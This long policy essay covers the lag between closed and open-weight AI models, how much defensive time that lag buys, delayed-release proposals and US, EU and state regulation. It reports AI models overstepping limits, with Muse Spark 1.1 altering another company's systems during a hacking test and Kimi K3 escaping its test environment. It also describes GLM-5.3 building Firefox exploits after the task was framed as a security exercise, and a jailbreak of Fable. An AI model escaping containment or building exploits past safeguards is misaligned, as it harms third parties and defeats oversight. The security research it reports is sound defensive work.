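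If safety concerns lead companies to delay releasing their best models, the usual measurements of the gap could become misleading. With an extra three-month delay, for example, open-weight models would appear to be catching up because the public closed models would be older. Yet the true lag might grow, since followers can't distil a model they can't use.

Open-weight developers also have internal models. Moonshot, for example, chose not to publish the more dangerous version of K3.1 Pro. Such models don't shorten the lag for the public, but the developers are closer to the frontier than their published models are.

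### How earlier forecasts turned out

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the gap to widen in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. He argued that anyone could compete while companies published their methods, but that open-source developers would find it much harder to keep up as the important ideas became secret.

He was right that the companies would become more secretive. But DeepSeek soon followed OpenAI with a strong reasoning model, and Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag are too close together to show that the lag has grown. The study of 17 tests, however, found that the gap had grown since early 2025. The gap may therefore have widened somewhat, but secrecy didn't stop open developers from catching up with each new kind of model.

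Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword made the opposite forecast. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended that trend, which would reach zero around December 3, 2026, about six months after the forecast.

On December 3, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on an index from the same firm. Dborin had offered that date half as a joke. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had barely changed, staying just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately.

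The gap should also level off before it reaches zero, unless followers have become as good at research as the leaders. Followers gain less from copying and distillation as they get closer to the leaders, so they have to make more of their progress with their own ideas and chips.

Lambert's February 2026 forecast has so far been more accurate than both of the more dramatic predictions. He thought the best open models would most likely continue to trail by six to nine months, and that they would stay close in coding. Private tests from the first half of 2026 mostly found a lag in that range, although several measurements of hacking ability found a shorter one. In coding, Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Ten months is too short to tell whether the forecast was good or lucky.

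### How an open-weight model could cross first

An open-weight model could reach a danger threshold first if the company that already had the best model released its weights, so open developers wouldn't necessarily have to catch up. The leading closed developers have shown little interest in doing this, but Meta and Alibaba have shown how quickly such policies can change.

A follower could also discover a much better method. In the illustration above, open developers are still at a threefold disadvantage after copying, so a new method would have to more than triple the productivity of their computing, and the leaders would have to lack it. Lambert suggests that a way of combining expert models from different developers might be enough, as might a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. He thinks either is possible but unlikely. Epoch AI points out that testing ideas takes a lot of computing,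 and that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

The gap could also close if closed developers paused and open ones didn't. The open developers would catch up once the pause outlasted the true lag. A closed developer might instead hold back in only one subject, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of its training data. An open-weight developer that didn't do the same could then reach a biological threshold first, even with a model that was worse at almost everything else.

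The most likely exception is a specialised scientific model. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3, and that similar tools could be important in developing bioweapons. Many universities and small companies can afford to train a model of that size, and scientists typically publish the weights of protein models. A huge budget therefore gives the leading companies much less of an advantage in this field, and the first dangerous model could easily be one that anyone can download.

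## What the months between the two crossings are worth

A longer lag helps only if defenders use the extra time. Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, that an open-weight model will match it in L months, and that defenders need D months to prepare. If they start at once, people are exposed to the open-weight model for

max(0, D − L) months.

Each extra month of lag cuts exposure by a month until L equals D. Beyond that point the defences are ready in time, so more lag adds nothing.

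### How long people stay exposed

The table applies the formula to a browser flaw that needs a software update, a hospital network full of old equipment, and a new virus that requires detectors, protective equipment and a vaccine. The values of D are invented. A six-month lag is within the range that AISI and Barry measured for hacking, but nobody has measured the lag for biology.

| Defence | Months needed (D) | Exposure with a 6-month lag | Exposure with a 12-month lag | Exposure with a 6-month lag and a start 3 months late |
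|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser update | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital network | 18 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| New virus | 36 | 30 | 24 | 33 |

Doubling the lag doesn't help browser users, who were already safe. It halves the hospital's exposure but cuts exposure to the virus by only a fifth. Starting defensive work three months late adds as much to the hospital's exposure as shortening the lag by three months. A late start is likely, because a company may have a dangerous model for months before anyone outside knows about it.

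In practice, defences don't all arrive on one day. If a country secures its hospitals at a steady rate over D months, the average hospital is exposed for

(D − L)² ÷ 2D months.

With D at 18, the average hospital is exposed for nine months if there is no lag, four if the lag is six months, and one if it is 12. The first six months of lag therefore cut that exposure by five months, and the next six cut it by only three. The early months are worth the most, provided that the country doesn't leave its most vulnerable hospitals until last.

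### Marks's proposal

Exposure would be zero if developers published a dangerous model only after the defences were ready. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, proposed roughly this in *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023). He borrowed the idea from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw normally tells the people affected, gives them a deadline to fix it, and then publishes the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it announced the break but waited 90 days to release the method, so that people had time to stop using the function.

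Under Marks's proposal, a developer that wanted to publish a model would go through four steps.

1. Evaluators work out what serious new harms the model would make possible. They can retrain it, add tools and ask the best closed model for help, as its future users could.
2. The developer discloses the dangerous abilities to the government, an outside monitor or the people affected. Marks leaves open which.
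3. The developer works with those people until society can withstand the harms. If the model writes phishing emails as well as a human expert, for example, a free and very reliable detector has to be available first. If it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, governments might have to shut down DNA-synthesis companies that don't screen their orders.
4. The developer publishes the weights.

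Marks thought Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, would have passed at once because it enabled no serious new harm, but that a model that could explain how to turn rocks and air into a black hole would never pass.

Unlike a security researcher, the developer cannot set a deadline. The model stays unpublished until the defences are ready, even if that takes ten years. Marks recognises that this gives everyone else little reason to hurry, and suggests that governments could fine companies that delay.

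Ngo took the idea from Marks but prefers a waiting period of fixed length, because he expects red tape and special interests to bog down an open-ended process. Suppose the wait is three months on top of a six-month lag. The hypothetical hospital network, which needs 18 months, would still be exposed for nine months. But if the deadline frightened the hospitals into finishing in half the time, they would be ready on the day of release. A deadline is much less likely to halve the time a vaccine takes, so Ngo's version seems better suited to software and Marks's to pandemics.

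Marks also used his proposal to answer a common argument for banning open release. The argument is that a model above some level of ability would threaten human survival if everyone had it, and that somebody will eventually publish one. Marks replied that people estimate this level for today's world. By the time anyone can publish such a model, stronger closed systems will probably exist and defenders may be using them to watch for attacks, so a model that would be catastrophic now might be harmless then.

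This is a good reply to anyone who treats the fatal level as fixed, but that level rises only if people build the defences. Marks also pictured open models trailing by two years, about four times the lag in hacking in 2026. He guessed that within a few years the best models might be able to cause a major catastrophe if someone published them, and that nobody could close the gaps until after "the singularity", when events would be beyond human control. His procedure would then amount to a ban on publishing them. He regards this as a strength, since the same rule would allow release after a quick check if the optimists turned out to be right.

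He endorsed the proposal only about 50%, mainly because he doubted that evaluators could foresee every harm. A small team would be looking for harmful uses with much the same tools as the millions of people who could look after release. A model might also be safe alongside today's best closed model but dangerous in combination with the next one.

One reader raised a related worry, that better ways of retraining a model could make it dangerous after release. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. Evaluators who tested K3 in July would have had to predict how much better K3.1 Pro would be at exploits three months later. Most outsiders couldn't afford that much training, but another AI company could.

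### Toner's adaptation buffers

Marks would delay a model until society is ready for it. Helen Toner assumes that dangerous abilities will spread, and asks what people should do before then. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when frontier models gain an ability and when widely available models gain it.

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks such controls can work at the frontier, because training the best model takes an enormous computing cluster. But she thinks they work badly for keeping a fixed level of ability out of reach, because reaching that level gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed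 less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

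Toner's buffer can begin before a closed model is dangerous, as soon as people can clearly see the ability coming. If they have F months of warning and use them, exposure falls to max(0, D − L − F). In the invented example of a new virus, a year's warning would cut exposure from 30 months to 18. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. She therefore wants more trials of how much AI helps people with such work, and modest delays before developers publish equivalents of frontier models.

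She suggests using the time to, among other things, teach the operators of power and water systems about AI-driven attacks, plan how to recover from a large one, develop antivirals that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Much of this work doesn't require AI, so a government could begin without access to any company's best model.

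Toner is not confident that the buffers will be long enough. If AI improves very fast, several threats may arrive together, and their values of D can add up. If the same engineers have to build defences against two threats, and each defence takes 18 months, the second won't be ready for three years. She also doesn't claim that the approach would work against loss of control. Although people have adapted many times to criminals with better tools, they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

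### Whom withholding delays

Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of three groups that want access to a dangerous AI system. Sophisticated attackers, such as spy agencies and rich criminal gangs, can try to steal the weights, distil the system or buy access through a middleman. Opportunists attack only if it is easy. Defenders are scattered across many organisations and often have fewer ways round a restriction than attackers do.

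Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year of finding a good enough substitute. In the baseline case, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. If the developer published the system today, the expected gain to a group after t years would be

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the system is to the group, λ is the group's rate, and e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have been without a substitute. With equal usefulness, set at 1, publishing adds 0.50 for defenders after one year and 0.39 for sophisticated attackers. On these figures, withholding the system hurts defenders more than the people it is meant to stop.

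The opportunists complicate this because they have almost no other way to get such a system, so they gain nearly the full 1. The case for withholding then depends mainly on how much harm they would do. It also depends on how quickly each group finds substitutes. If defenders found them at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at 0.2, publishing would add 3.7 times as much for the attackers as for the defenders.

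Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions to compare four policies.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the system under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. When Commey widened the ranges, keeping control did best in 32.3% of cases, nearly the same share as publishing with safeguards. The exercise is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

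The most practical result concerns early access for defenders. It gives them a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do so at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months, and early access lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is 11%. It would still be 11% if early access lasted forever, because the attackers nearly always finish first. Extending early access doesn't help in such a case unless the defenders also speed up.

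Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for a fixed two weeks before publishing it, and Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must stay registered for as long as they want to use the models most capable of building exploits. On Commey's baseline figures, in which defenders take about five months on average, two weeks of early access would succeed about 9% of the time and six months about 60%.

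Those rates are only illustrative, but Z.ai's own numbers also suggest two weeks was too short. In August the company said GLM-5.3 had helped security teams find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them decades old. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. It didn't say how many of those had fixes. Two weeks later, anyone with the hardware could use the same model to look for them.

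Commey's main point is that three periods which people tend to treat as one are different:

- the lag between the release dates of comparable closed and open-weight models
- the time a particular attacker needs to get a usable substitute
- the time defenders need to put protection in place

A spy agency that steals a closed model can use it before the lag ends. An amateur may have to wait until well after, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. The exposure formula is therefore more accurate if L is the time until a given attacker can use such a model. Suppose the open-weight model is released six months after the closed one, a spy agency steals the closed model two months after its release, and a gang needs a month after the open-weight release to set up its machines. A network that takes 18 months to secure, counting from the closed model's release, is then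 exposed to the agency for 16 months and to the gang for 11.

The model's constant rates are a weakness, because an open-weight release gives many groups a substitute on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such shared shocks. For real releases, Commey recommends tying the end of early access to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, which is closer to Marks's rule than to Ngo's.

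### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran the largest test of early access so far. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave the model to around 40 organisations, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability.

OpenAI took a few weeks to come close to Mythos Preview's hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. No earlier model had completed it. A difference of one attempt is too small to show which model is better at this attack, but Mythos Preview was clearly better on ExploitBench.

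Most defenders kept their head start after this. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted one only to vetted security workers. A criminal who couldn't get past the guardrails was hardly better off than before. The first close substitute that anyone could download was GLM-5.3, at the end of August. The head start against ordinary criminals therefore lasted a little under five months, still shorter than the low end of Anthropic's estimate.

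Some defenders had less than the full five months to prepare because of two government steps that were meant to improve security. The Wall Street Journal reported in spring that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. In June, the government issued an order that Lawfare describes as a worldwide ban on access to the model.

### What defenders fixed

Companies that own their code used the time well. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update from Anthropic, reports that several of its roughly 50 partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months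 combined.

The results were far less impressive for volunteer-maintained software, which makes up much of what other programs depend on. In May, Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, reproduced Anthropic's figures for open-source projects. About five months into the project, close to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the security company VulnCheck made its own count from Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic (2026) has since published newer totals.

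| Date | Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About five months in | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The middle row leaves out reports that Anthropic withdrew or marked as duplicates. By the time people could download a model nearly as good at building exploits, maintainers had fixed roughly 200 of the reported flaws, and about 2,100 had no confirmed fix. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

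In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic had a fair answer to the first complaint at the time, since software companies and researchers normally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that period remained. It also said it was probably missing some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them.

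Ninety days is no longer enough time to patch most reported flaws. At most 39% of the flaws reported by May 22 were known to be patched in November, more than five months later, and that figure assumes all 629 known patches were for those flaws. Some of the remaining reports will be mistaken, since Anthropic sent many of them without an independent check. But outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so mistaken reports are unlikely to make up most of the backlog.

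There are too few people to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and make sure the fix doesn't break anything else. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies checking their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Giving every maintainer a model as strong as the attackers' would therefore not be enough unless the model also reduced this work.

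Even after maintainers fix a flaw, devices are safe only once they have the new version. One of the fixed flaws was in wolfSSL, cryptographic software used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Anthropic's totals don't include installations of the patches.

So the five months were worth a lot to Mozilla and Cloudflare and much less to a small open-source project, or to a hospital that relies on one. They were also worth less than the number of patches would suggest. If a program has 100 flaws that a strong model could find and exploit, and its maintainers fix 12, an attacker who needs only one still has 88 to choose from. Fixing flaws helps more when an attack has to combine several of them, as attacks on modern browsers usually do.

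### From fix to exploit in Firefox

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it sends the new version to users. It describes these fixes as ordinary improvements, but a skilled reader can sometimes recognise them. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap.

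In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap. They gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the researchers told the model to look for fixes users did not yet have, then left it to choose the flaws and plan the attack. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

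GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $1,000 per version. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. An attacker could have used the same method to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

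The $1,000 leaves out the cost of getting started. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. But an attacker would pay for most of that only once. At $1,000 each, attacks on a new version every week for a year would cost another $52,000, well within the budget of a successful criminal gang. No company that hosted GLM-5.3 blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same.

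To attack the newest versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the flaw revealed by the published fix with an unpublished one. Together, the two flaws let it bypass Firefox's remaining protections. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, even though the team spent about $100,000 more on them. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

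Mozilla was among the best-prepared defenders. It had used Mythos Preview since the spring and had fixed hundreds of flaws, yet an open-weight model still broke into every version the researchers tried. The earlier fixes may still have made attacks more expensive or less numerous, but they did not remove the weakness in how Mozilla released its fixes.

Changing the release process could be quicker than finding every flaw. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates weekly. If a fix is public for seven days before users get it and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, even people who update immediately are exposed for five days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them through testing faster. They also advise against publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

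Keeping source code secret may not protect other software for long. In a separate test, Anthropic gave 21 security patches for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, without the source code, and the model built complete exploits from eight of them. Ament and colleagues haven't tested whether open-weight models can do the same, but they expect the threat to grow. So Microsoft and its customers already have a clear warning and can use whatever time remains to get updates installed faster.

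## Which rules reach which developers

The companies-first argument holds only if work on the leading companies also helps when a dangerous open-weight model arrives later. Whether regulation helps then depends on its trigger, the feature of a developer or model that makes a rule apply. A rule that binds OpenAI may not bind the company that publishes a similar model six months later.

### Compute, size, ability and use

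Many laws and bills use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts as roughly

6 × (parameters used for each token) × (tokens of training text).

Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers usually set the threshold for regulation at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. K2 is below both, although it was one of the best open-weight models of 2025. Suppose a university group trained a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token. With 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as K2, and the model would probably be weaker.

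A fixed line also goes out of date. If the first model with some dangerous ability takes C operations, and better methods divide the number needed by a each year, developers can get that ability while staying under a line of T operations after

ln(C/T) ÷ ln a years.

If C is 10²⁷, T is 10²⁶ and a is 3, that takes about two years. If distillation also cuts the required compute to a third, it takes about one year.

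A company's size is easier to check, because revenue and spending appear in its accounts, but it is only loosely related to the danger of a particular model. Tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring the danger, but nobody can run them until the model has been trained, and by then it may already be a risk inside the company.

Rules on use, which Howard preferred, leave developers free to train and publish what they like. They apply when someone uses a model in a setting such as a power grid. They restrain hospitals and banks more than they restrain criminals, who are breaking the law anyway.

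### The case for regulating large developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations. The rules would cover a developer that, for example, spent more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing.

Their main example of a bad trigger is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer operations than that. Reasoning models also improve when they get more time to think about a question, and training compute doesn't include the computation they do in that time.

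Even counting the operations is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing it used to generate training data, or a failed experiment that added nothing to the final model. Developers would have a reason to choose the answers that kept them under the threshold, so inspectors would have to audit every training run.

The positive case for their proposal is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might guard its research secrets badly, for example, or fail to notice an insider sabotaging its safety systems. Financial regulators already supervise whole firms for similar reasons, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

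The Hugging Face incident strengthens the case for regulating whole companies, because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the break-in. A regulator with broader authority could have asked how the company contained its tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could refer directly to dangerous abilities, because experts disagree about which ones matter and how to measure them. This objection is still fair for deception, but it has become much weaker for hacking since 2025, now that two governments run regular tests and OpenAI has declared one of its own models "Critical".

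The main weakness of a size trigger is that a small or foreign developer can release a dangerous model. Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3, is both small and foreign. It spends so much less on computing than the leading American developers that a threshold high enough to exempt American start-ups might well exempt Z.ai too, even if American law applied to it.

Lawmakers could fix part of this by adding a trigger based on what a model can do, though the rules still wouldn't reach the foreign developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for such a trigger, since they want size to be the main trigger but not the only one. Developers of any size would have to run a cheap screening test before publishing weights. With GLM-5.2, for example, ten attempts at one of AISI's simulated attacks would cost less than $500. Only models that did well on the screening test would need the expensive tests, in which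 experts remove the model's refusals and retrain it.

According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Ball, a former White House adviser, has since become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the companies his proposal would cover.

### California, New York and the European Union

California was the first state to pass a frontier AI law, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025). It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties.

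Every developer above the compute line must publish a report when it releases a new model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers' reports must include the results of their risk assessments and explain what part outside evaluators played. These developers must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally.

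SB 53 covers open-weight models. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so a developer that publishes weights must produce the same report as one that opens an API. But California cannot use the law to block a release. The legislature also weakened the bill to meet objections. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes included dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

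New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state and requires large developers to publish safety protocols. Lawmakers amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it now uses revenue instead of compute to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. One difference that may prove important is that the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules under the Act as well as enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York could tighten the requirements without passing another law.

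The EU's AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold of the three. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also give models below the threshold that designation. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025 to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

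Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this is of little use once people have downloaded the weights. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing rules weren't equipped for this problem.

### Washington's exemption for open models

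The Trump administration chose a narrower approach. A June 2026 executive order set up government testing of powerful models before release, and officials finished the details in August. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the scheme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, though executives thought refusing was risky. The companies most likely to take part were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

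Outsiders cannot check these terms. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish them, and CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that they were still unpublished in September.

If the reports are right, the exemption creates an odd incentive for an American company with a powerful hacking model, which could avoid the review by irreversibly publishing the weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a case close to this. During a hacking test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would be exempt. MacCarthy adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment,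 though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

MacCarthy also answers the objection that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. He points out that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards through distillation or retraining. But the provider of a closed model can close an account or refuse to retrain the model, so a better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

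Congress may replace this system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If it overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the new federal powers would have to make up for the loss of those state rules.

A bill that Anthropic drafted drew complaints from both sides in October. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations because he feared it would cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because the university group in the example above would cross that threshold with a project only 1.6 times as large. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder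 to stop. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### Orders to cut off access

The government can act much faster against a closed model. The June 12 order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak of Fable. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbreak exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

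The government soon relented. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised in return to give federal testers its frontier models before release. Anthropic's account suggests that the order was an overreaction. But the order also showed that a government can cut off everyone's access to a closed model within hours.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy suggests using hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud computing companies as chokepoints. The US could forbid those businesses to host or run a model that failed a safety test.

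Critics reply that a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since anyone else could download a copy abroad. That is probably true of spies and organised criminals. It is less true of amateurs while the best open-weight models need dozens of AI chips, because most amateurs would have to rent the chips, and rental is a chokepoint. This chokepoint will weaken as people become able to run equally capable models at home.

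Washington has so far been milder towards Chinese models. Some officials raised the idea of restricting them over alleged distillation, but industry lobbied against it. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Restricting only American developers could be counterproductive. Just Security warns that shutting down their open-weight work would push users worldwide towards Chinese models and probably wouldn't slow China down.

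### Four developers under the same rules

The table applies each rule to four developers. The university group is the hypothetical one with a 70-billion-parameter model. The entries for Moonshot and Ergo depend on how much computing each model took.

| Rule | Leading closed US company | Moonshot | Amazon, for Ergo | University group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | full duties | on paper, above 10²⁶ operations; full duties only with revenue above $500 million | full duties above 10²⁶ operations | none |
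| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | full duties | much as in California, if the model operates in New York | much as in California | none |
| EU AI Act | systemic-risk duties | the same, above 10²⁵ operations | the same, above 10²⁵ operations | lighter duties |
| White House framework | voluntary testing of models strong at hacking | not covered | exempt | exempt |
| An order like June's | can end access within hours | can restrict only American hosts and clouds | useful only before release | useful only before release |
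| Spending trigger | covered | covered only if spending is high and the law applies abroad | covered | not covered |

Moonshot is the hardest developer to regulate. Kimi K3.1 Pro would come under SB 53 only if training it took more than about 33 times as much computing power as training Kimi K2. Even then, California would have to enforce the law against a company in Beijing. The EU has the best claim to regulate Moonshot, but if the company didn't comply, the Commission could do little about copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

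Amazon is much easier to regulate because it has plenty of revenue and its headquarters are in the United States. The government could therefore regulate Ergo, but the White House chose to exempt it.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he outlined a law to bring this about, though he still opposes a general pause. The law would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block releases and internal use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near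 the frontier.

The most unusual proposal would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, though it could keep using its older models for that. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, but it can still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait.

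A 60-day wait doesn't delay progress by 60 days. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of W days, the company gets through only W/s days' worth of the work it could have done with the new model, so each generation of models arrives

W × (1 − 1/s) days

later. If W is 60 and s is 1.5, the delay is 20 days. Over six generations it comes to 120 days.

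Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar total with a much more detailed model of AI progress. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates use a model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent.

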